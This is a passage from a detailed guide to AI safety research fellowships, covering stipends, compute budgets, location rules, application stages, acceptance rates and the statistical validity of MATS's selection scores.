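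A stipend that would cost an experienced American engineer tens of thousands of dollars in lost pay can be a pay rise for a British one. The engineer in Leeds from the previous section might earn £60,000 a year, or about £1,150 a week. MATS would pay her about £1,190 a week, at the exchange rate implied by Anthropic's new stipends, and would also house her in London. Anthropic's old London stipend was twice her salary, and the new one is three times her salary. A programme with a limited budget may therefore find experienced engineers more easily in Britain.

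Health insurance is a further expense in the United States, where many people get it through an employer. Anthropic gives fellows access to benefits, which vary by country. Neither MATS nor Constellation lists health insurance among its published benefits, so American applicants may want to ask about it before accepting. US law lets many people keep a former employer's plan for a limited period if they pay the whole premium, which can be expensive for a family. Engineers in Britain or Canada have public health care, so insurance is less of a concern for them.

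MATS describes its stipend as a private grant for independent research and participation in an educational seminar programme, and warns that fellows may owe tax on it under the rules of their country of residence. Fellows may have to set money aside to pay this tax later, which can surprise people used to an employer deducting tax from their wages.

Recent graduates without dependants can most easily afford a fellowship, as can engineers with savings, a working partner or an employer who will grant unpaid leave. Anthropic aimed its first call at mid-career professionals, who are more likely to have children and a mortgage, and its pay is high enough to make taking part realistic for them, at least during the four months of the fellowship. Other programmes that want mid-career engineers would probably do better to offer a few months of bridging pay or a contribution to family health cover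 than to raise everyone's stipend slightly.

### What a compute budget buys

An ordinary experiment shows how far $15,000 a month goes. Suppose a fellow wants to know whether training a model on honest answers makes it lie less, or only makes it refuse more often. She chooses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, with 70 billion parameters. She prepares three sets of training text:

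- honest answers to questions that tempt the model to lie
- the same answers mixed with ordinary questions that the model should answer in full
- unrelated text of the same length, as a control

She trains five copies of the model on each set, because a difference between two single runs could be luck. She then asks the 15 trained copies and the original model the same 4,000 questions, and counts lies and refusals separately.

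Researchers commonly estimate the computation needed for training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If each training set has 100 million tokens, one run takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A high-end processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 29 hours. The model is too large for one processor, so in practice she would split the run across several, which finishes sooner at a similar cost.

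At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, each run costs about $88 and all 15 cost about $1,310. Testing adds $384 if each of the 16 models takes eight processor-hours to answer the questions. Grading the 64,000 answers with a commercial model, at an assumed half a cent each, adds $320 and brings the total to about $2,000.

Few experiments work the first time. A fellow may find that the questions are flawed, that the grading model mislabels cautious answers as refusals, or that she needs a fourth training set to rule out another explanation. Four rounds would cost about $8,000, a little over half of a fellow's monthly compute budget at Anthropic or Astra. Under MATS's summer 2026 terms, the same work would have used two-thirds of a fellow's compute budget for the entire programme.

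Training the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would far exceed the budget. Developers of recent open models have used around 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as much text as in one of her runs. By the same formula, the computation alone would cost about $13 million. A fellow who wants to know how early training shapes a model's later behaviour must therefore use a much smaller model, or find a developer that has published copies saved at intervals during training. Long reinforcement learning on a large model, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from a score, can also exceed the budget, as can studies with many human participants. Paying 1,000 people $20 each would cost more than a month's allowance.

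AI agents make it easier to spend money without learning much. A $15,000 budget would cover model access for 15 of the 48-hour, five-agent runs in the study by Chen and colleagues, not counting processor time. A fellow can spend a month's budget in a few days if she starts many agents before checking that the benchmark measures what she wants.

### Why fellows work on public models

In its first call, Anthropic required every project to use open-source models and publicly available APIs. In later postings, it said only that fellows would "primarily" use such tools. OpenAI does not give fellows access to its internal systems.

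Laboratories have good reasons to keep short-term outsiders away from those systems. Someone who can copy an unreleased model's parameters can take one of the company's most valuable assets, and each additional account gives an intruder another possible way in. Vetting a fellow and teaching her to use internal tools could also take a good part of a four-month placement.

The rule also helps fellows. A paper about a public model reveals few trade secrets, so its author has less to negotiate with the company before publishing. Other researchers can repeat the work and build on it. One group of Anthropic fellows released a method for drawing attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an answer. Anthropic says the release has let other researchers trace these steps in supported models and test their explanations by changing values inside the model and watching the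 output. Public access also lets fellows compare models from different companies. The fellows who put 16 frontier models in simulated companies needed models from several laboratories, and Anthropic's internal systems would have been little help with its competitors' models.

Work under these limits can still have practical consequences. Anthropic reports that fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agents also found two previously unknown flaws.

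Through an API, a fellow can usually see what a powerful model writes but not the computation that produced it. She can inspect and alter that computation in an open-weight model, but such models are often less capable than the best commercial ones. A fellow who wants to study deception in the most capable models therefore has to either work without access to their internals or study a weaker model, and results from the weaker model may not hold for the stronger ones.

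Commercial providers can update or withdraw a model halfway through a project, so careful fellows record the exact version and save every output. Providers may also run filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers. An experimenter who does not know about the filter could mistake a blocked request for a refusal by the model.

Fellows also cannot test a safeguard on the company's real traffic or see how it affects millions of users. A mentor at the laboratory can partly make up for this by repeating the experiment on an internal model. Work done outside can reach a deployed product when staff adopt it, as happened with the fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks, which became part of Anthropic's protections. Projects designed so that a mentor can rerun them in a day or two probably have the best chance of reaching deployment.

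### In person or remote

Constellation is the strictest of the four programs about location, while OpenAI lets fellows choose where they work. MATS strongly encourages fellows to come to Berkeley or London but considers remote requests individually, and its decision depends mainly on the mentor. Anthropic at first required fellows to work full-time from Berkeley or London, with case-by-case exceptions, but later relaxed this requirement.

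MATS argues for working in person because much of the benefit comes from daily contact with the cohort and others in the field. Constellation makes a similar case for its centre, which it says has more than 300 visitors a week and offers shared meals, weekly seminars and tabletop exercises. Anthropic and OpenAI safety fellows can work in the same building as Astra fellows, so a fellow there may meet researchers from several employers.

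This contact probably matters most to engineers from other industries, who need references from people in the field. In a shared office they can meet several possible referees and get help with a broken experiment in minutes instead of waiting for a weekly call. A researcher who already has collaborators in the field gains less by moving.

Remote work suits people who cannot leave home for three to five months. MATS says many mentors will accept it for reasons such as family obligations. MATS can also reduce a fellow's hours from 40 a week to 20, but only for exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities, and not for fellows in the United States on J-1 visas. Anthropic considers requests from people who cannot commit to the full four months. Its stipend also buys more for fellows who work from home somewhere cheaper than Berkeley. MATS fellows who stay at home may gain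 little from the housing it offers.

These arguments are based on experience and plausibility rather than on trials comparing remote and in-person research. Comparing the later careers of MATS's remote and in-person fellows would not show which arrangement works better, because MATS reserves remote places for exceptional candidates, who might do better than average wherever they worked.

Visa problems can determine where a fellow works. MATS arranges J-1 visas for Berkeley and can probably accommodate fellows in London if they fail to get one, but it offers no visa support there. A fellow without the right to work in either country may only be able to participate remotely, if the mentor agrees. During the extension, MATS fellows can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely with their mentor's endorsement.

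## Application stages, rolling deadlines and the odds of admission

Even engineers who can afford a fellowship and are allowed to attend it are unlikely to be admitted. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers. One applicant it admitted to the next cohort spent 35 to 40 hours applying, mostly in a single week.

### Anthropic's stages

Applicants to Anthropic first submit a CV, work samples, references and their reasons for wanting to work in a particular research area, according to Built In. Anthropic checks references at this stage, so applicants should warn their referees before they submit. Technical assessments and interviews follow, and finally a research discussion. Constellation manages the applications and interviews for Anthropic. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic asked people to apply to only one of its safety and security programmes.

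Anthropic doesn't publish the number of people who pass each stage or describe the research discussion in detail, but interviews at other programmes give some idea of what to expect. A candidate for an OpenAI team's stream at MATS received a paper the day before, presented it in a 25-minute interview and then answered questions about an essay from the application. At Astra, a Google DeepMind interviewer similarly surprised yeedrag, a student who blogged about applying to seven programmes, by asking about a research proposal that yeedrag had not thought about for some time. Rereading their applications beforehand would have helped both candidates.

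### MATS in summer 2026

MATS publishes much more about its process. Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, and MATS told candidates for one earlier cohort that a mentor would "independently review" their application. The Summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review, according to MATS (2026). MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
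|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Advanced to streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose their tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which removed about one in ten. MATS then used language models to grade the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, it combined the grades as follows:

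total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was only adjacent to the work of the streams they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Software engineering made up 10.5% of the total, so ten extra points for it raised an applicant's total by about one point, while ten extra points for directly relevant research raised it by five. An engineer with an excellent industry record and no research would have struggled under this formula, even though the programme said it welcomed all backgrounds.

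MATS writes that about 600 people advanced to streams, but its table shows 804. The smaller number probably refers to the empirical track alone, where 638 advanced. Applicants who advanced chose particular streams, and mentors reviewed them, invited some to work tests or interviews and ranked their favourites. Of the 189 people ranked by at least one stream, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

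The first screen and the graded criteria, which did not involve mentors, removed 1,399 people, two-thirds of all those who received no offer. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a test or form explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who do. This ban is consistent with the screening process, since MATS wants to assess the applicant's own reasoning, but a person may not read what the applicant has carefully written.

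Of applicants who selected the empirical track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 2.2% of those who selected compute infrastructure. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of these offers may have been for a different track. The figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing between tracks.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, selects his MATS fellows on a separate, earlier timetable. MATS has described his work test as about 12 hours of research. For summer 2026, he planned to admit the best 32 or so applicants to a five-week online exploration phase in February and March, then take about eight of them into the full programme in June. The exploration phase gives him far more evidence than an interview would, but about three in four participants complete it without getting a place in the full programme.

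### What changed in autumn 2026

MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building for its autumn cohort, and changed its assessments. It said it would use standardised tests in the second stage, for certain tracks, to measure the skills "most predictive of success". The person MATS admitted to the OpenAI team's stream has described how this worked in practice.

The first form took one to three hours and consisted of a CV, two essays and the names of referees. A week later the applicant learned that they had advanced. They then had about a week to sit two tests of about 90 minutes each and write a separate application to each stream, while MATS contacted their referees. In one test, the applicant wrote code to evaluate a language model's output, with help from an AI assistant. In the other, they read a fictional AI-related scenario, suggested possible explanations and proposed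 a sensible order in which to investigate them.

In an earlier MATS round, yeedrag took a different coding test, in which candidates had to extend and reorganise existing code without using AI. yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 and received no offer, whereas the autumn applicant scored 435 out of 600 and got in. A perfect score is therefore neither required for admission nor enough to secure it, but two cases can't show whether either test predicts research ability.

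The autumn applicant had a planning paper, two mathematics papers and a software internship at a large company on their CV, but no machine-learning experience. They applied to nine streams and were accepted by one, which was among their favourites. Their interview came several weeks after the second stage, an offer followed within days, and MATS gave them a few more days to reply. They had been about to start a master's degree, and had to withdraw and cancel their housing in a hurry.

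Applicants to MATS used to be able to hold several of its offers at once. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a 2024 forum post, describes one applicant's twelve interviews and five acceptances. MATS now combines rankings from streams and applicants and sends each successful applicant a single offer. Mentors therefore no longer lose their first choice to a colleague, but applicants can no longer compare offers from two mentors.

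### Fixed and rolling calendars

Anthropic set a deadline of 20 January 2025 for its first cohort but made offers on a rolling basis and encouraged people to apply early. A year later it set a single deadline, 12 January 2026, for the cohorts starting in May and July. It now accepts applications continuously, with a cut-off for each cohort. According to Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the cut-off for the July cohort was 26 April, and Anthropic might consider later applications for future cohorts. The cut-off for the January 2027 cohort is 18 October.

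OpenAI's pilot had one fixed application window. MATS also uses fixed windows, but it has three a year, so anyone who misses one can apply in the next within months.

| Programme | Applications close | Date for offers | Programme starts | Closing date to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 26 April | None announced | 20 July | 12 weeks |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 3 May | None announced | 29 June | 8 weeks |
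| OpenAI, 2026 | 3 May | By 25 July | 14 September | 19 weeks |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June | Late July | 28 September | 16 weeks |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September | Early to mid-November | 19 January | 19 weeks |
| Anthropic, January 2027 | 18 October | None announced | January | 11 to 15 weeks |

When a fellowship has a fixed application window, applicants know when to expect an answer, but the wait can be long. Someone who applied to OpenAI on the opening day, 6 April, might have waited almost 16 weeks. Applying early brought no obvious advantage, so an applicant might as well have used the extra four weeks to improve the application.

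Offers from different programmes rarely arrive together. Anthropic's July cohort started five days before OpenAI's last date for notifying successful applicants, so someone who applied to both might have had to begin one fellowship before hearing about the other. The same problem arises this winter, because MATS plans to send offers in early to mid-November, two to four weeks after Anthropic's 18 October cut-off, and may want an answer within days. Applicants who prefer Anthropic can reduce the risk of a clash by applying well before the cut-off and telling Constellation about any competing offer, although Anthropic doesn't promise a decision by any particular date.

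Employed engineers also have to give notice. OpenAI gave successful applicants at least seven weeks between notification and the start of the programme. That is enough for one month's notice but not for three, which is common in senior British jobs. The engineer in Leeds would have nine to eleven weeks between a MATS offer and a January start. If her contract required three months' notice, she would have to negotiate an earlier release or ask to start late, which MATS says it may allow in individual cases. Programmes could help by telling finalists early that an offer is likely, so that they can start discussing notice with their employers.

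The second stage can be harder to fit around a job than the programme's start date. At MATS, the autumn applicant spent 24 to 29 hours on tests and stream applications in about a week. A student between terms can manage that, but an engineer working 40 hours a week would need every evening and both days of the weekend. If two programmes set the same deadline, one application will be worse. Allowing applicants two weekends would add a week to the selection process and would probably bring programmes better applications from people in industry.

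### Setting the bar in a rolling round

With a fixed application window, selectors receive every application at once. They can give all applicants the same test and take the top scorers, but they have to ask busy mentors to review thousands of applications within a few weeks. Rolling review spreads out the work, but selectors must judge early applicants against people who have not yet applied.

Suppose a programme has 20 places and expects 400 applicants, half applying early and half late. Both halves are equally strong, every score is accurate and everyone offered a place accepts it.

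| Score | Early applicants | Late applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Above 85 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 to 85 | 6 | 6 |
| 75 to 80 | 10 | 10 |

The best 20 applicants are those who score above 80. Selectors who set the bar at 80 from the start will fill the cohort with these 20, ten from each half.

If a fellowship sets its admission threshold at 75, it will make 20 offers to early applicants and have no places left. Ten late applicants who scored above 80 will miss out, and half the places will go to weaker candidates who applied sooner.

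If a fellowship sets its admission threshold for early applicants at 85, it will admit only four of them and must fill the other 16 places with late applicants. Only ten late applicants score above 80, so the last six places will go to people who score between 75 and 80. The fellowship will already have rejected six early applicants with higher scores.

Setting the admission standard too low does more harm here than setting it too high, and is harder to correct. Selectors can keep promising early applicants on a waiting list, but they can't decently withdraw an offer. Applicants on the waiting list may have to turn down other work while they wait, however. Selectors could instead hold back ten places for the second half, but they would then need to see all the early applicants before choosing the best ten. This would turn the rolling round into two short rounds with fixed deadlines.

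Programmes that run several cohorts a year can also offer a strong late applicant a place in the next cohort. Their selectors can use scores from earlier cohorts to see how many applicants usually reach a given mark. This works only if the test stays much the same, so programmes that repeatedly replace their tests to keep up with AI tools will lose the comparison.

### Acceptance rates and their denominators

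MATS says it selects about 4% to 7% of applicants, and the rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives a rate of 5%, based on MATS's earlier announcement of 2,368 applications. MATS's later analysis counted 2,203. Removing duplicates explains only seven of the 165 applications in the difference, and some of the others may have been incomplete.

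The roadmap puts the acceptance rate for Anthropic's autumn 2025 fellowship at no more than 1.6%, based on 32 participants and over 2,000 applications, and cites a post on X. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), a university news story about one successful applicant, also gives 32 places and 2,000 applicants. The number of places is consistent with Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025), which reported in July that Anthropic intended to take approximately 32 people. The number of applicants is less certain, because both sources may rely on the same message to successful candidates and neither cites a count published by Anthropic.

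Anthropic probably admitted roughly one in 60 applicants to its second cohort, or fewer. This is not its current acceptance rate. More than 200 people have now taken part in the programme, so later cohorts must have been larger, and the number of applicants has probably risen too.

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, says its acceptance rate is typically around 3% and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5% of applicants. It doesn't give the number of applicants, but a cohort of about 25 at that rate implies more than 800. Pivotal's intake grew from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025, so a rise in applications would not necessarily have made places harder to get.

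| Programme | Acceptance rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers among 2,203 applicants |
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | At most about 1.6% | 32 places; 2,000 or more applicants, second-hand |
| Pivotal | About 3% | Programme's own typical rate, without counts |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | About 20% | People who applied to three to five projects |

SPAR can take far more people than a programme that has to provide desks and stipends. Its admission rate also depends on people applying to several projects. yeedrag, who applied to five projects, gives a rate of 18% for the whole cohort. Someone who applies to only one popular project probably has worse odds than either figure suggests.

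An applicant's chances of an offer rise as they advance. At MATS in summer 2026, offers went to 16% of those who advanced to streams and 24% of those invited to a work test or interview. For someone deciding whether to spend another 12 hours on stream applications, the 16% is more relevant than the overall rate, which includes many people MATS rejected before that stage.

### Hours spent applying

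MATS (2026) says most people finish its first form in one to two hours, but most of the work comes later. The autumn applicant spent about two hours on the form, four on the tests, 20 to 25 on applications to streams and ten preparing for the interview. They wrote around 4,500 words to answer 14 questions, including 1,000 for a stream that did not interest them much.

In hindsight, the applicant thought 24 hours would have been enough. They advised applying to three to five streams, choosing streams with several mentors where possible, and proposing research not already suggested in the mentor's last paper. They also regretted reading the interviewer's old papers, because they never came up.

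yeedrag recorded the time spent on seven programmes:

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | No offer, after one work test |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI internship | 3 | No decision at the time of writing |

The total was about 61 hours, because the two-hour coding test for MATS also counted for Astra. Astra took longer than most because it had a five-hour research assessment, in which candidates received a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. A longer process is not necessarily more selective. ERA required only a form, a recorded interview and an hour with an interviewer, but yeedrag recalls that it admitted about 1% of applicants.

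Applying the autumn applicant's lower estimate to the numbers from summer 2026 gives a total of about 20,400 hours across the applicant pool. This assumes that all 2,203 applicants spent two hours on the form, the 804 who advanced spent another 16 on tests and stream applications, and the 519 with invitations spent another six. The total is roughly ten years of full-time work, or 160 hours for each offer. Because the process has stages, the average applicant in this calculation spends only nine hours. Asking everyone for the full 24 hours at the start would more than double the total.

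Pivotal has responded by shortening its main form, which now takes most people under an hour, plus another 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Only shortlisted applicants do the video interview, work task and personal interview.

### The expected value of applying

Pivotal also published a calculator for people who wonder whether a place at such long odds is worth the effort. It amounts to this:

expected value = p × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − (hours × value of an hour)

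Here p is the chance of admission. "Other benefits" covers career prospects, contacts and the good the applicant hopes to do, all expressed in pounds. The £10 is the value of what the applicant learns by applying.

In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of admission. The stipend is £7,500, she values the other benefits at £8,000 and she would give up £3,000 of part-time income, so a place is worth £12,500 to her. Applying takes four hours, which cost her £80 at £20 an hour. Her expected value from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180, so she should apply.

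Another example is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of admission, who would give up £16,000 and values the other benefits at £10,000. A three-hour application at £60 an hour costs £180, so the result is −£20 despite the better odds. The result rises to +£40 if the application takes two hours, or to +£180 if it takes three hours but the stipend is a senior fellow's £9,500.

Nine weeks away from work would cost the engineer in Leeds £10,350 in salary. Suppose she values the other benefits at £10,000 and her time at £30 an hour, and needs three hours to apply. If she is admitted, she is £7,150 better off before counting the time spent applying. With a 3% chance of admission, applying is worth about £125 after subtracting £90 for her time. It breaks even at a chance of just over 1%.

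The result turns negative if she has to resign and then spends three months looking for work. She loses another £14,950, so attending the fellowship leaves her £7,800 worse off. At a 3% chance of admission, the formula now gives −£314. This exaggerates her loss because the calculator counts every admission as attendance, when she could decline the offer and lose only the time she spent applying. For an engineer with a good job, it is more useful to work out whether she would accept an offer, which depends mainly on her prospects after the fellowship.

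Most of the results depend heavily on p and on the value of the other benefits, which is a guess. If a programme wants only exceptional people, a few applicants may each have a good chance while most have almost none, so the 3% average would be a poor estimate for nearly everyone. Pivotal suggests that applicants compare themselves with past fellows, but warns them not to rely on this too heavily.

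The comparison with free time is also doubtful for people applying to many fellowships, because an evening spent on one application may be taken from another with better odds. The £10 for information seems high when a rejection contains no explanation, and low when an interview gives the applicant a first serious conversation about their research idea. Finally, the formula counts the hours for every stage. At MATS, an applicant who would spend 24 hours on a complete application should expect to spend about nine, because most people stop early. Counting all 24 would discourage some people for whom the first two-hour form is worthwhile.

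### Feedback and second chances

Almost every programme tells rejected applicants to try again. In a collection of rejection letters from about 20 organisations, nearly half also recommended BlueDot, which is of little use to someone who has already finished its courses. The same letter can go to a person who just missed a place, a beginner who needs another year and a governance researcher who chose the technical track by mistake.

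Applicants who got furthest have the strongest case for individual feedback. They have spent the most time applying, and they may be only one project or one better reference away from a place. Without an explanation, they may spend months fixing the wrong weakness or leave the field.

Feedback takes staff time. MATS made no offer to 2,077 applicants in summer 2026, and spending ten minutes on each would take one person almost nine working weeks. Giving feedback only to the 393 of them who were invited to a work test or interview would take about two and a half weeks, at 15 minutes each. MATS already varies its letters by stage, and one applicant who reached the third stage received long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach.

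Feedback can also mislead applicants. The autumn applicant applied unsuccessfully to Astra and to OpenAI's own fellowship before MATS admitted them to an OpenAI team's stream. Telling them after those rejections that they lacked machine-learning experience would have been accurate, but it might have persuaded them not to apply to MATS. When candidates are almost equally good, selectors may have no reason for a rejection that would help the applicant next time. Feedback that suggests unlawful discrimination can also create legal risk. Describing what strong and weak answers to each question contained avoids some of these problems and takes the same effort for 20 applicants as for 2,000.

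Some rejections are mistakes. SPAR initially rejected yeedrag, which surprised the two mentors who had held interviews, and reversed the decision after yeedrag asked about it. Applicants who hear conflicting things from a mentor and the programme have good reason to ask about it.

Former applicants and others in the field have proposed that programmes share what they learn about applicants. A programme could write a reference for each person who narrowly missed a place, describing their strengths and weaknesses and why it had no place for them. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so spending half an hour on each would take less than a working week. Another programme could then skip part of its own assessment. This would only work if programmes trusted one another's judgement and applicants consented to their data being shared.

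A common application would save more time, and parts of one already exist. Astra let yeedrag reuse the references and coding score from MATS. Constellation runs Astra, manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and answers applicants' questions about OpenAI's. It is therefore well placed to offer one form and one set of tests for all three, if Anthropic and OpenAI agree.

Programmes should be more cautious about sharing their admission decisions with each other. If an applicant has an independent 5% chance at each of three programmes, the chance of at least one offer is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If all three adopt the first programme's decision, the chance stays at 5%, and one mistaken rejection shuts the applicant out of all three. Sharing references and test scores avoids most of the duplicated work and still lets each programme make its own decision.

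## How well selection predicts research performance

Programmes gain little from sharing test scores unless the scores predict how well people do research. At MATS, application scores have been fairly good at predicting which applicants mentors would choose, but much worse at predicting how mentors rated those people after working with them. A widely used coding test did not usefully predict those ratings.

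These findings and the stage-by-stage numbers for summer 2026 come from a set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses compare applications to five MATS cohorts with mentors' choices, mentors' ratings and later publications. They are unsigned and on a general-purpose web host, and MATS does not appear to have confirmed publicly that they are its own. They are probably genuine, because they draw on applicant records that an outsider could hardly have obtained. Their figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors also match MATS's *Summer 2026* page, and they mention a colleague called Sanyu, whose MATS staff profile, *Sanyu Rajakumar*, says he runs the application process.

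An AI coding agent probably did much of the work, since the technical notes refer to a file that people use to instruct Anthropic's Claude Code. The tables deserve more trust than the conclusions drawn from them, because nobody seems to have checked all the commentary against the tables. For example, one analysis gives the top tenth of applicants a 60% to 70% chance of being ranked by a stream. That would be at least 101 people, but the analysis's own table shows that streams ranked only 97 people in the entire top fifth.

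### AUC and rank correlation

The analyses use two statistics. One is AUC, which applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, such as whether any mentor wanted an applicant. In that case, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor wanted has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor wanted. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

Ratings have several levels, so MATS compared them with application scores using Spearman's rank correlation. This method ranks the fellows by score and again by rating, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. Identical rankings give +1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. In a group of 70 fellows, chance alone will often produce a correlation anywhere between −0.24 and +0.24, so a small correlation in one cohort means very little.

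### Scoring the engineer in Leeds

The formula MATS used for the summer 2026 empirical track gives a score from 0 to 4, with 50% of the weight on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills.

Suppose the engineer in Leeds applies after a year of preparation. She gets 4 for software engineering, 2 for machine-learning engineering and 2 for mathematics, so her technical execution is (0.50 × 2) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 2) = 2.6. Her one mentored project earns 2 for research skills. It was only adjacent to the work of the streams she wants, so MATS multiplies this by 0.85, which leaves 1.7. With 3 for soft skills, her total is:

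(0.50 × 1.7) + (0.35 × 2.6) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.21

According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46, and those who did not averaged 1.78. With a total of 2.21, she would be a borderline case. If her software engineering had earned only 2, her total would have been 2.00, so her outstanding record in industry adds just 0.21. A stronger project on a topic her chosen streams work on could earn 3 for research skills with no deduction, raising her total to 2.86.

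MATS staff chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested them on 480 applicants who had reached the streams, and found that weighting all five qualities equally predicted mentors' choices just as well as the staff's weights (an AUC of 0.675, against 0.674). Weights fitted to the data reached 0.710, but this figure is inflated because they were tested on the same applicants used to fit them. The fitted weights gave machine-learning engineering no credit, but mentors may still value it. People who are good at it tend to be good at software engineering and mathematics too, so a formula can't easily separate the effects of the three skills.

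Mentors in different areas also want different people. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mentors in interpretability streams favoured mathematics and relevant research, while those in control and oversight streams put the most weight on software engineering and soft skills. An engineer with ordinary mathematical ability may therefore have better prospects in control than in interpretability. The evidence is thin because it comes from one cohort, in which mentors in the two groups of streams ranked 41 and 59 people.

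### How well the formula predicts mentors' choices

Of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, 147 were ranked by at least one stream. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the formula predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.82. Among the 791 people who reached the streams, the AUC was only 0.68.

The higher figure is inflated because MATS used the formula to decide who reached the streams. Mentors never had a chance to rank the other 892 applicants, most of whom had low scores because low scores were the reason for their rejection. The AUC for the whole pool compares each ranked applicant with 1,536 unranked ones. Of these, 644 (42%) had reached the streams, and the ranked applicant had the higher score in 68% of those comparisons. For the whole-pool figure to come out at 0.82, the ranked applicant must have had the higher score about 93%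 of the time against the 892 who had not reached the streams:

(0.42 × 0.68) + (0.58 × 0.93) ≈ 0.82

Even a meaningless score would look good on this test. Suppose MATS had sorted applicants alphabetically and sent only the first half to mentors. Alphabetical order would predict nothing among those who got through, but every ranked applicant would come before everyone in the rejected half, so the AUC for the whole pool would be about 0.75.

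The fairer figure of 0.68 means that the formula ranks an unwanted applicant above a wanted one about one time in three. It works best for low scores. MATS reports that streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring 30% of those who reached them, and recommends using the score as a minimum standard.

An AUC of 0.68 measures only how well the formula predicts mentors' opinions of applicants they have not yet supervised. Mentors and language models read much of the same material, so they could make the same mistakes. Other hiring studies have the same limitation. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) modelled which of its 85 applicants for an engineering job would pass the initial screening. The results show what CEA looked for, but not who would have done the job well.

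Neel Nanda's trainees are an exception because someone had already seen them work. Twenty-three of them also went through the main MATS process, and 14 failed at the stage where MATS applied the formula. At least one stream, possibly Nanda's own, still ranked eight of those 14. Either the formula missed something that showed up in their work, or Nanda values qualities it was not designed to measure. MATS will need their later results to determine which.

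### The coding test

Before 2026, MATS asked applicants to take a standard assessment from CodeSignal, a company that sells timed programming tests to employers. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings.

| MATS cohort | AUC for admission | Applicants | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
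| 7 | 0.71 | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

In all three cohorts, applicants with high test scores were more likely to be admitted. Selectors could see the scores, so this partly reflects how much they relied on the test. Once fellows had started work, those with higher scores got no better ratings than the rest.

Mentors rated fellows on knowledge of their research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Coding ability should matter most for execution, but the correlations between execution ratings and the coding score were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. Including safety knowledge and commitment in the overall rating therefore does not fully explain the coding score's poor result.

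Weighting the three cohorts by size gives a combined correlation of about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to +0.06). CodeSignal advertises that its score ["correlates assessment performance with on-the-job outcomes"]. That claim is about employment in general, and it could be true of ordinary programming jobs even if the test fails to distinguish good research fellows from better ones.

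MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. But these ratings cover only people MATS admitted, and selection can hide how well a test predicts performance.

### How selection hides a real relationship

A weak programmer gets into a competitive fellowship only by being exceptional at something else, such as research taste. Among fellows, weaker programmers therefore tend to have better research taste than stronger ones, which can cancel out the advantage of programming well. Statisticians call the wider problem range restriction, because fellows vary much less than applicants.

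A simple model shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that coding skill and research taste are unrelated among applicants, that both are normally distributed, and that each accounts for a quarter of the variance in performance. The other half is noise from causes such as an overly busy mentor or an unworkable project. Among all applicants, coding skill then has a correlation of 0.50 with performance.

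Now a programme adds each applicant's coding and taste scores and admits the top 10%. All the fellows have high totals, and the variance of those totals is only 16.9% of what it was among applicants. Coding and performance each keep 58.5% of their original variance. The correlation between them falls to

0.50 × 0.169 ÷ 0.585 ≈ 0.14

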